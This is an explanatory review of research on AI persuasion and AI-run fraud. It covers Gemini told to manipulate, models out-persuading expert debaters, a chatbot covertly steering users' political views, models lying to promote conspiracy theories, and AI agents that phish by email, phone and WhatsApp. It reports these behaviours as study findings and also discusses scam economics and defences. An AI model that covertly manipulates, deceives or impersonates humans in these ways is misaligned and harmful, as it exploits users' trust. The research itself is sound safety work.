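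Both the chance to ask questions and the quality of the cards affect the comparison between the model and the cards. The cards were as one-sided as the model, but people who chatted could also ask questions, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest helped them engage with the technical details of the investment task. The cards also differed in quality. In the health study they were presented as reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well. Gemini did badly in that study, perhaps because its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions. Volunteers found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The persuasive cards and dull chatbot could together explain much of the weak result in health.

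The two right-hand columns are more informative about manipulation because they compare the same model pursuing the same hidden goal under different rules. In policy, the instruction to manipulate made no detectable difference. In finance, it strengthened existing preferences (49% against 42%) but did not detectably change how many people switched funds or staked their bonus. In health, it made a clear difference to switching, though there the more restrained Gemini had done worse than the cards. For most outcomes, a one-sided argument without deliberate deception worked about as well as one with manipulative tactics.

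People's responses also varied by country. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. On health and policy, Indians were more likely to commit money or sign up to something, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A developer that tested only Americans, or measured only opinions, would have missed this.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

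Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another language model check every response in the policy conversations for eight tactics. These included appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, attacks on an out-group and attempts to sow doubt about institutions such as the media. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Almost the same number of people changed their minds in both cases.

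One reason may be that some tactics backfire. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while people who heard attacks on an out-group or doubts about their sources of information were more likely to. Fear, guilt and attacks on out-groups were the three most common tactics, so their opposing effects could have cancelled each other out in the total.

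These correlations don't show what caused what. Gemini may have resorted to guilt when a volunteer was already resisting, in which case guilt would accompany failure even if it helped a little. The researchers also ran many comparisons without correcting for the chance that a few would look significant by luck. To find out whether guilt works, they would have to randomly assign some volunteers to a guilt-laden version of an argument and others to a plain one.

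Errors in counting the tactics could also have hidden a real relationship. The judging model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a set of harder cases. People also agreed poorly with one another. If experts and ordinary readers can't agree whether a warning about hospital closures is a fair point or fearmongering, a count of such warnings is a rough measure at best.

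The simplest explanation is that most of the persuasion did not come from the tactics. Even when told to manipulate, Gemini used none of the eight tactics in about 70% of its responses, and in both groups it had plenty of ordinary arguments to use. Experiments by other researchers, described below, suggest that such arguments are the main source of a model's persuasive power.

Propensity is much easier for safety testers to measure than efficacy. Software can scan a million transcripts overnight, whereas a trial with thousands of volunteers takes weeks. On these results, though, the scan can't replace the trial, because the two measures didn't rise and fall together. A model trained to avoid using guilt and false urgency might be just as good at changing minds as before.

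### What Google made of the results

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation alongside cybersecurity, weapons and automated AI research. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level for manipulation. The large effects in finance don't contradict this conclusion, since the level concerns severe harm and the volunteers were risking about a pound. But Google has not published a numerical threshold, so outsiders can't judge how close an odds ratio of 4.76 is to the critical level. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study may not predict behaviour in the real world.

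Google's safety report for a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, runs to 217 pages. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the release, that Google could not rule out in its frontier assessment that the model had reached various thresholds. This describes the assessment as a whole, so it doesn't show how the model did on manipulation. Mowshowitz also complained that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant.

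### Models against skilled human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is better at persuasion than the people a campaign or a criminal gang could hire. A comparison with cards can't show this. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

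In the first three experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were all instructed to rely on information.

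Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the humans a fair chance against the AI. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the positions they thought they could argue best. The top prize was £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations.

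| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

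No individual human persuader did better than the models' average. The best, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the experiments that included debaters. Among volunteers who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

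In the fourth experiment, each volunteer could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude about 21 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

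Both effects had largely faded when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the volunteers in September 2026. Among those who answered again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the donation volunteers received a new £1 to give or keep, those who had talked to Claude were no more generous than the rest.

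### What makes the models persuasive

The debaters took 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment in which the AI's replies had to be as short and as slow as a debater's, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

They attribute this to the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Humans who made more claims were also more persuasive. But the restriction changed the length, the speed and the number of claims at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

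*Just the Facts* (2026) isolates the cause better by having a model try to talk people out of conspiracy theories under different instructions. The model did much worse when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without any instruction to persuade, it reduced belief by about 12 points, about as much as the standard version. This is good evidence that the model persuades people through facts and counterarguments, at least where their beliefs rest on supposed facts.

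In the same experiment, a version that kept its answers short used roughly half as many words and a third fewer claims, yet it was not detectably less persuasive, which suggests that more claims are not always better. It still made nearly 18 claims per conversation, more than the restricted AI in Hackenburg's experiment. Each extra claim may add less than the one before, so that going from 12 to 18 matters more than going from 18 to 27. The subject could also explain the difference between the two experiments, since one decisive fact can discredit a conspiracy theory but can rarely settle a policy question.

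*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg worked on, found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model. The study covered 19 models and more than 42,000 people, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), a summary by the Oxford researcher Felix Simon. Additional training aimed at persuasion increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model did, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. A developer that tests only its standard model could therefore underestimate how persuasive it would be after further training by a well-equipped campaign.

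Models persuade mainly with factual claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Volunteers also could not tell when a persuader was misleading them. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the volunteer's feeling that the other side had lied.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. On average, models arguing for a theory raised belief in it substantially, and models arguing against it lowered belief. People whom a model had misled rated it as more informative than people it had corrected did. An instruction to provide only accurate information greatly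 reduced a model's ability to promote the theories, but this safeguard depends on whoever instructs the model choosing to include it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

Google's measure of propensity covers eight tactics, including false promises and false urgency, but not invented statistics. A model that made up 30 plausible figures in a calm and friendly tone could therefore score close to zero, even though the other experiments suggest that this method works best.

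### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers paid people to have all these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

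After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's views differ.) On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

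The covert chatbot may well have been less persuasive because people heard fewer arguments from it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may mention an economic policy once in two months, or never. Secrecy itself probably wasn't the cause, since in *Just the Facts*, people whom researchers had warned about the model's intentions changed their minds about as much as people who had no warning.

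For covert campaigns, the result is most relevant to anyone who controls a popular chatbot and wants to tilt its answers. A one-point shift after eight weeks of access is small, but among ten million users it would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close vote if the shift lasted until polling day and carried over from opinions to ballots. A company or government could also choose a subject that comes up more often, such as the candidates in the last weeks before an election. Velez and colleagues tested one policy, and a chatbot that constantly steered conversations towards it might have had more effect, or might have annoyed people into leaving.

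An influence operation that runs fake accounts, by contrast, has no captive users and must get strangers to reply. Political campaigns that openly use AI to text voters offer a rough guide to how hard this is. One American firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent more than 3 million messages in the 2026 midterm campaign, which led to about 35,000 conversations. If each conversation had worked as well as the open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the firm would have changed about 7,350 minds, or roughly one for every 400 messages. That estimate is generous, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already agree with it, and because it leaves out the fading of persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

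*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps: a person must receive a message and then accept it. Simon reports the paper's estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is useful but much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest, because a chatbot reduces only the cost of getting people to accept a message.

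Models persuade better than the usual alternatives once they have someone's attention. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that success in such studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports a narrower claim, that the obstacle is getting people to have the conversation. Their open conversation worked very well on people who had been using the chatbot for weeks.

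A patient operator could get around this obstacle by concentrating on a few people, for example by using a fake colleague or admirer to raise the same subject with one official every day for two months. Neither the covert chatbot nor the 14-minute debates resemble this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. This kind of sustained contact matters most for the European code's "high-stakes decision-makers".

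### Simulated people

Trials with human subjects are slow and expensive, and ethics committees won't allow the most harmful versions. Developers therefore often use a second language model in place of the person, as Anthropic did in the influence-campaign test it called inconclusive and OpenAI did in its con-artist game. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used human subjects for its July 2025 persuasion results, but for an update in early 2026 it tested how well newer models persuaded other models. Higher scores for persuading models would not show that the newer models had become more dangerous to people.

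Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, which allows a rare direct comparison with human ones. They told the model playing the participant how much it knew about the subject and how strongly to resist.

| Share of Gemini's responses with a manipulative tactic | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Told not to deceive | 8.8% | 22.3% |

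Gemini manipulated more when instructed to, with both simulated and real participants, but its rates with and without those instructions were more than twice as high in the simulation. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave in a conversation. They could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no real person would see the results, which may have contributed. A developer could use simulated people to check whether a new model manipulates more than the last one, but the percentage is not a reliable forecast of what users will experience.

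That comparison covered only how often Gemini tried to manipulate people. Its success is harder to simulate. A simulated participant told to be knowledgeable and resistant will tend to act that way, so the share of participants Gemini "persuades" depends partly on those instructions. A simulated participant also reads all of a 294-word reply, never gets bored and has no money at stake. Researchers could test whether simulated people change their minds when real ones do by running the same conversations with both, using several models that differ in persuasive skill. If the models ranked in the same order with both groups, simulations could at least be used to screen new models before a trial with real people.

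### From opinions to fraud and intrusion

A fraudster can profit by persuading very few people. Someone who approaches 100,000 people and takes $5,000 from one in a thousand makes $500,000. Opinion studies are designed to detect shifts across a whole group, and an average shift of 13 points could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way. Only the second pattern would interest a fraudster. To learn about fraud from such data, researchers would have to identify the most persuadable few percent of participants and examine who they were.

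Changes in opinion also predict action poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models had sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg, who also worked on that study, and his colleagues note from its results that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information, which change opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A ranking of models by how far they move views on tax policy might therefore differ considerably from a ranking by how much money they can extract.

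The donation experiment comes closer to fraud, because people parted with money. But they gave at most £1, which they had just received, to a famous charity, in a study they had agreed to join. Someone sending their savings to a stranger has far more reason to hesitate. The experiment still suggests that a model can use some of a fraudster's methods. Volunteers rated Claude well above the canvassers for getting them to plan how they would give and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones, as fraudsters do when they ask for a small payment first.

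Social engineering can work even if the effects fade. Unlike a campaign, which needs voters to stay persuaded until election day, a thief needs the victim to believe the story only until the bank transfer goes through. The hospital technician in the earlier example had to believe it only for the few minutes it took to reset a password.

The explanation for the models' advantage applies least well to that phone call. The technician held no opinion that needed changing, and 37 factual claims would have made him suspicious. The caller needed a believable identity, a plausible emergency and quick answers to awkward questions. A phone call also removes the model's advantage in speed and length, since nobody can speak 294 words in a second. The AI did as well as coached elite debaters when it was held to a human pace in writing. If it could match that standard on the phone, a gang that had struggled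 to find even one convincing caller could run hundreds at once. But debating and impersonation are different skills, and neither Hackenburg's team nor Akbulut's tested speech.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested Gemini only as the manipulator in the conversation. They did not measure how much it would help a criminal write a script or forge an email, and they left romance and companionship for later work. King says Google plans to study audio, video and models that act on their own. Trials in which models write phishing messages or play the scammer measure these crimes more directly, because they record whether the target clicks, gives up a password or pays.

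## How well do models carry out phishing and scams?

Models can write phishing emails that people click on, get people to reveal secrets over the phone, and keep up a friendly correspondence for a week while passing as human. It is less clear whether they do these things better than human criminals, because few trials have compared a model with a skilled person doing the same job, and their results conflict. For ethical reasons, none of the trials took anyone's money, so they all leave out the last step of the crime.

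### The 2024 spear-phishing trial

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that carried out every step of a phishing attack up to the click. A model searched the web for information on each target, compiled a profile, then wrote and sent an email. The 101 participants, recruited mainly around universities, thought they had joined a study of targeted marketing. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups and recorded who clicked the link in their email.

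| Who wrote the email | What it said | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spammers (control) | A spam email, edited until it got past filters | 12% |
| Human experts | One invitation to join research projects, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, drawing on the profile | 54% |
| AI with a human checking | The same, with small corrections where needed | 56% |

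Models caught up with human writers within a year of *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). In that trial of 112 people, GPT-4's emails got clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, while emails that people designed using a set of rules for deceptive messages got clicks from 69% to 79%.

The equal scores in 2024 overstate the model's skill relative to the experts', because the model had a personal profile of each target while the experts sent everyone the same text. Each group also had about 25 people, so a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%.

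The saving in labour is much clearer. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to do the job by hand, mostly to look people up. The automated system did it for about four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets and described the wrong person for 4%.

Heiding and colleagues used these figures to build a simple model of a phisher's profit. The income from one email is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to money (which they estimated at 2.35%), times the amount taken (which they estimated at $136). After costs, an expert's email earns about $1.72 and an AI email about $1.67, but the expert sends two an hour and the AI system sends sixty. The model also subtracts the average Russian wage, which the phisher could have earned in an honest job. The expert then loses $2 an hour and the AI user makes about $95, a gap due entirely to speed.

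Building the system would cost about $16,000 in labour, so an attacker would need about 10,000 targets to break even. The weakest assumption in this estimate is the 2.35% conversion rate, which is the typical rate at which legitimate marketing turns interest into sales. Nobody had measured the equivalent rate for fraud. At the lowest rate the researchers considered, 0.6%, the attacker would need 54,000 targets. The researchers also left out the time a criminal spends turning a click into money, so they probably overstated the profits.

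*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, June 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same click rates as the earlier version. By the time it was published, the models it tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were far behind the frontier.

### People rating messages

Some researchers ask people to judge deceptive emails rather than sending them to targets. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected public Instagram posts from 200 people and had models use them to write about 18,000 phishing emails. Ten to 15 posts per person were enough. In a study with 70 participants, the AI emails seemed less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive and scored better on all eight qualities measured.

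Archived phishing emails are a low bar for comparison because somebody recognised each one as phishing, so the best human work is probably missing. The AI emails also drew little from their targets' posts. A typical one mentioned between 17 and 50 names, places and other specifics, but only one or two came from the posts, and the model had invented most of the others. The researchers never sent the emails to the Instagram users, who were best placed to notice the invented details.

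*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails about their own jobs. The participants supplied their name, workplace, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each of them eight emails at four levels of personalisation, using more of this information at each level. Each extra level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that a participant would choose to click by 28%. Between the lowest and highest levels, the emails became about 7 points more convincing and the odds of clicking doubled.

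Participants found some of the most detailed messages less believable, because a detail was wrong or vague, or because the request came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use for it. Real attackers would make more such mistakes, since they would have to find the facts themselves. The participants also knew that every email was simulated phishing, and people read an email very differently when they have been told it is fake.

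### Emails in real inboxes

Sending emails to unsuspecting people gives more realistic results, but a click rate means little on its own. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports that university employees clicked on 12.5% of 192,840 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020, before criminals had chatbots. Other organisations report click rates of half that or less. The rate depends on the bait, the audience and their training, so useful trials send AI-written and human-written emails to similar people at the same time.

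*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a much-reported trial on older adults that had no such comparison. The researchers sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. Reuters journalists had used chatbots to produce several dozen emails and picked the nine most likely to work, as a gang might, according to the Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025). For context, the same report mentions that 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails that companies sent their own staff in 2024 succeeded.

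The 11% figure for older people is a share of people, while the company's 5.8% is a share of emails, so comparing them doesn't show that AI phishing works twice as well on older people. Of the 268 emails Heiding and Lermen sent, 12 succeeded (4.5%), which is slightly below the company figure. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. The trial shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that fool some older people, but it provides no evidence that these emails work better than ones written by humans.

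*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared phishing emails written by a model with those written by communications professionals, on about 9,000 employees of an American university. The emails seemed to come from inside the organisation, as if an attacker had already taken over a colleague's account. The study also recorded who entered a password after clicking, which is closer to a break-in than clicking alone. Overall, the model's emails did as well as the professionals'. Results were about equal when the sender appeared to be the recipient's supervisor, and the model did clearly better with a message about current events at the university.

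The largest trial of personalised AI phishing took place during a staff training exercise at a German university. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) started with only email addresses. Software searched for each address and passed the results to small open models, which wrote a profile and an email. Of the 3,310 people sent these emails, 10.0% clicked. Each type of generic email went to more than 2,000 people, and 3.7% clicked when a model had written it, compared with 4.1% when a human had.

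Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. But personalised emails went only to people with some public information online, while most generic emails went to people with none, who seem to click less in general. Emails to people with no public information also failed to arrive more often, so some of their accounts may have been inactive. It would be fairer to compare the personalised emails with the generic ones sent to about 600 people who did have public information.

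| Public information about the recipient | Personalised, by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A moderate amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among similar people, the personalised emails did about one and a half times as well as the generic AI email and twice as well as the human-written one. The generic figures in the first three rows each come from only about 100 people, so these ratios are rough. Personalisation seems to have made almost no difference for the people with the most information online. One reason may be that the models paraphrased long profiles until few recognisable details remained.

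The same trial produced the clearest case of a human outperforming the models. A security researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, using the same kind of material as the models. Of those who received an email, 24.2% clicked. This need not contradict Heiding's result, because both the human-written emails and the models were different. Heiding's experts wrote one email for everybody, and the AI they were compared with was one of the best models of its day. In the German trial, the researcher tailored every email, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small informal test, but they did not measure whether it got more clicks.

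Company staff may be easier to fool than this university's well-trained employees. Czybik and colleagues report that in trials by Weinz and colleagues at organisations of different sizes, AI-written emails without personalisation got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. None of the published trials covered here compares a 2026 frontier model with a human expert who has equal information and time, so it is still unclear which writes better phishing emails.

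### Phone calls

Voice phishing has been harder to scale than email because a person has to talk to each target. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, connected GPT-4 Turbo to speech software and a phone line and had it call 240 people. Each participant played the secretary of an invented company and had a sheet of information about it, some of it confidential. Each took three calls, two of which were harmless. In the third type of call, the caller posed as an IT specialist who needed the secretary's password, a personnel officer who needed the secretary's social security number, or another company's chief executive who wanted the boss's direct number.

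Just over half the participants (124) gave the secret away. The participants' instructions made a large difference, as these rates show (calculated from the counts of successful and failed calls).

| What the researchers told the participant | Gave away the secret |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 77% |
| Secretaries shouldn't give confidential information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 38% |
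| The company has suffered phone attacks and staff must protect its information | 33% |

Passwords were the hardest secret to get, but 35 of the 80 people the bot asked for one still gave it. Across all types of secret, 48 people refused and either offered to pass the call to a colleague or asked for the request by email, which is roughly what a good help desk should do. The bot then hung up.

Of these trials, this one is closest to the hospital call in the earlier example. But the secrets were fictitious, the participants had agreed to play a helpful secretary, and nobody would lose a job or a patient's records over a mistake. The trial also had no human callers for comparison, so it shows that a model can do the task, but not that it does so better than a person with a phone.

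Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The technology was clumsy by today's standards. When participants spelled out a password letter by letter, the system often treated a pause as the end of the sentence and interrupted them.

### A week of friendly messages

Romance and investment scams depend on trust that builds over weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested a seven-day version of this process. In the study, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Software around the model added typing delays, small mistakes, a memory of earlier days and offline periods at night.

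On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the humans with 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI partner in questionnaires, and sent it most of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive". Several briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, usually because it knew so much.

With 22 people, those percentages represent ten installations against four. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may not have been equally appealing. The human partners were beginners who chatted as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and that many work under threat of violence.

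The result does not show that a model would take two and a half times as much money, because a free app is a small favour and the conversations stayed platonic. There is firmer evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to expect a machine, and get them to like it. The long persuasion experiments described earlier did not test this, because their participants knew they were using a chatbot.

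### Better, cheaper or more conversations

A model could help a criminal by writing more effective messages, writing them more cheaply, or handling more conversations at once than a person can. The evidence is strongest for cost. In the German trial, an AI email cost about three cents and one in ten got a click, so each click cost about 30 cents. The human expert's emails got clicks more than twice as often, but each click took 29 minutes of work, which would cost about $2.60 at the Russian wage in Heiding's profit model and about $17 at the average American wage.

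The automated system's higher volume could more than make up for its lower click rate. At seven minutes each, the expert could write about 68 emails in an eight-hour day and expect 16 or 17 clicks. The automated system could write about 1,900 emails by running 24 hours a day on one graphics card, with 190 clicks expected.

Someone breaking into an organisation may need only one click, though, so cheap clicks are worth less to them than this suggests. If each employee decides independently, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one click needs about 9 of the expert's emails, 22 of the AI's personalised ones, or 57 generic ones. An employer with several hundred staff was therefore already exposed to generic emails before these models existed. AI makes more difference where the attacker can't send more emails, for instance against a small firm or a single official. Email quality matters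 most in those cases, which are also where the evidence for the models is weakest.

The trials suggest that AI emails do better than mass phishing when they are personalised, and about as well as a competent professional's standard text. In the only study where a careful human tailored messages to individuals under similar conditions, the human did much better, although the models were weak. AI beat humans by a wide margin only in the study that used a week of WhatsApp messages, which had the smallest sample.

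The ability to hold many conversations at once is potentially the largest advantage models offer for fraud, but no trial has measured how many victims one operator could manage this way. Figueiredo's phone system could run many calls in parallel, and the WhatsApp agent could presumably have talked to thousands of people. The best evidence that this capacity would matter comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and chat with them, mostly from scripts, and a model could take over much of that work.

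The interviews also suggest why it had not yet done so. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Some operations were testing a system in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once, but nobody reported a fully automated scam. Senior staff always took over to extract the money, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. If models increased the number of early conversations, these staff might become the bottleneck.

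### Models as a defence

Defenders can use the same models to screen incoming mail. In the 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, which would mean 15 needless warnings a day for an office worker who gets 100 genuine emails. Claude also often based its suspicion on the sender's address. An email sent from a colleague's hijacked account, the kind of attack that Bethany and colleagues simulated, would not contain that clue.

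Existing filters did much worse. Czybik and colleagues put 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial spam filter, which flagged one. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used moderation tools on romance-scam conversations, and the tools flagged none. Most of a romance scammer's messages are kind and attentive, so a tool that looks for threats, hatred or sexual content has nothing to flag.

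A model that follows a whole conversation might notice that it is leading to a scam. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with 300 scripted conversations about renting a home, of which 240 were scams. Five models read each conversation as it unfolded and, at up to five points, had to choose whether to continue, check something, warn the renter or stop. They also had to say what, if anything, was wrong. For example, the contact might be an impostor or a real agent with no right to let that flat, or the payment might be going to the wrong place.

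The five models intervened in between 0% and 96.3% of the scams, but none of them ever explicitly told the renter to do something unsafe. A developer that tested only for bad advice would have passed all five, including the one that never intervened. The models also sometimes gave a warning for the wrong reason. For example, a renter who is warned that the agent may be fake could check the agent's licence, find it genuine, and then feel more confident about sending the deposit to a criminal's account.

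The scammers in these scripts could not change tactics after a warning, and the scripts involved no human renter who might ignore it. People who have spent weeks falling in love with a scammer's invented persona may not want to hear from a chatbot that the person isn't real. A trial of defensive models would need to measure whether people keep their money, just as a good phishing trial would track what victims do after they click.

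Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations assume someone will click on a phishing link, and limit the damage by requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting what each account can reach. The second proof would help a lot against stolen passwords, but it would not have stopped the hospital caller, who got the technician to register a new phone for the login codes. It also doesn't protect people who decide to send money to a scammer they believe is a friend.

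## Do cyber evaluations count the step where a person is tricked?

Cyber evaluations mostly do not count the step where a person is tricked. The leading ones of 2026 concentrate on technical skills. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) hardest cyber evaluation is a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model practises attacks, and it has no employees to deceive. Such tests measure what a model can do once it has reached a network, but not whether it could trick someone into giving it access.

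### The stages of an intrusion

Security teams often divide an intrusion into the stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The attacker first researches the target and prepares tools, web addresses and accounts. They then gain initial access, the first foothold in the target's systems. Next they run programs there, arrange a way back in case someone changes the password, and try to gain an administrator's rights without setting off alarms. They use those rights to collect more passwords, map the network and move from machine to machine until they reach what they want to steal or destroy.

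In the hospital example, the phone call provided the initial access. Deception can also help at later stages, as when an attacker who controls one employee's mailbox uses it to write to coworkers, a situation Bethany and colleagues simulated in their phishing trial. Different criminals can also carry out different stages. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a growing pattern in which one group gains access and hands it to another, so a good caller who can't hack may still find a partner to do the hacking.

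### How attackers get in

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates break-ins at other organisations. In its 2025 cases, attackers most often got in through software flaws, but deception was much more common in cases involving cloud services. The overall shares below come from Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), and the cloud shares were reported by SecurityWeek.

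| Way in | All cases | Cloud cases |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |

The two kinds of phishing add up to 17% of all cases and 38% of cloud cases. The overall shares exclude investigations in which Mandiant couldn't identify how the attackers got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Deception probably played a part in some of the other categories too. Stolen credentials accounted for 16% of the cloud cases, and some of the owners may have typed their passwords into a fake login page. Insiders accounted for another 14%, and some may have been impostors, since Mandiant's caseload includes North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false names.

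Cloud services may differ because the provider usually patches the servers, which leaves an outsider fewer flaws to exploit, while a working login can open the account from anywhere. But two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were behind much of the voice phishing, so the 23% could drop quickly if the police caught their key members, or rise if other groups copied their methods.

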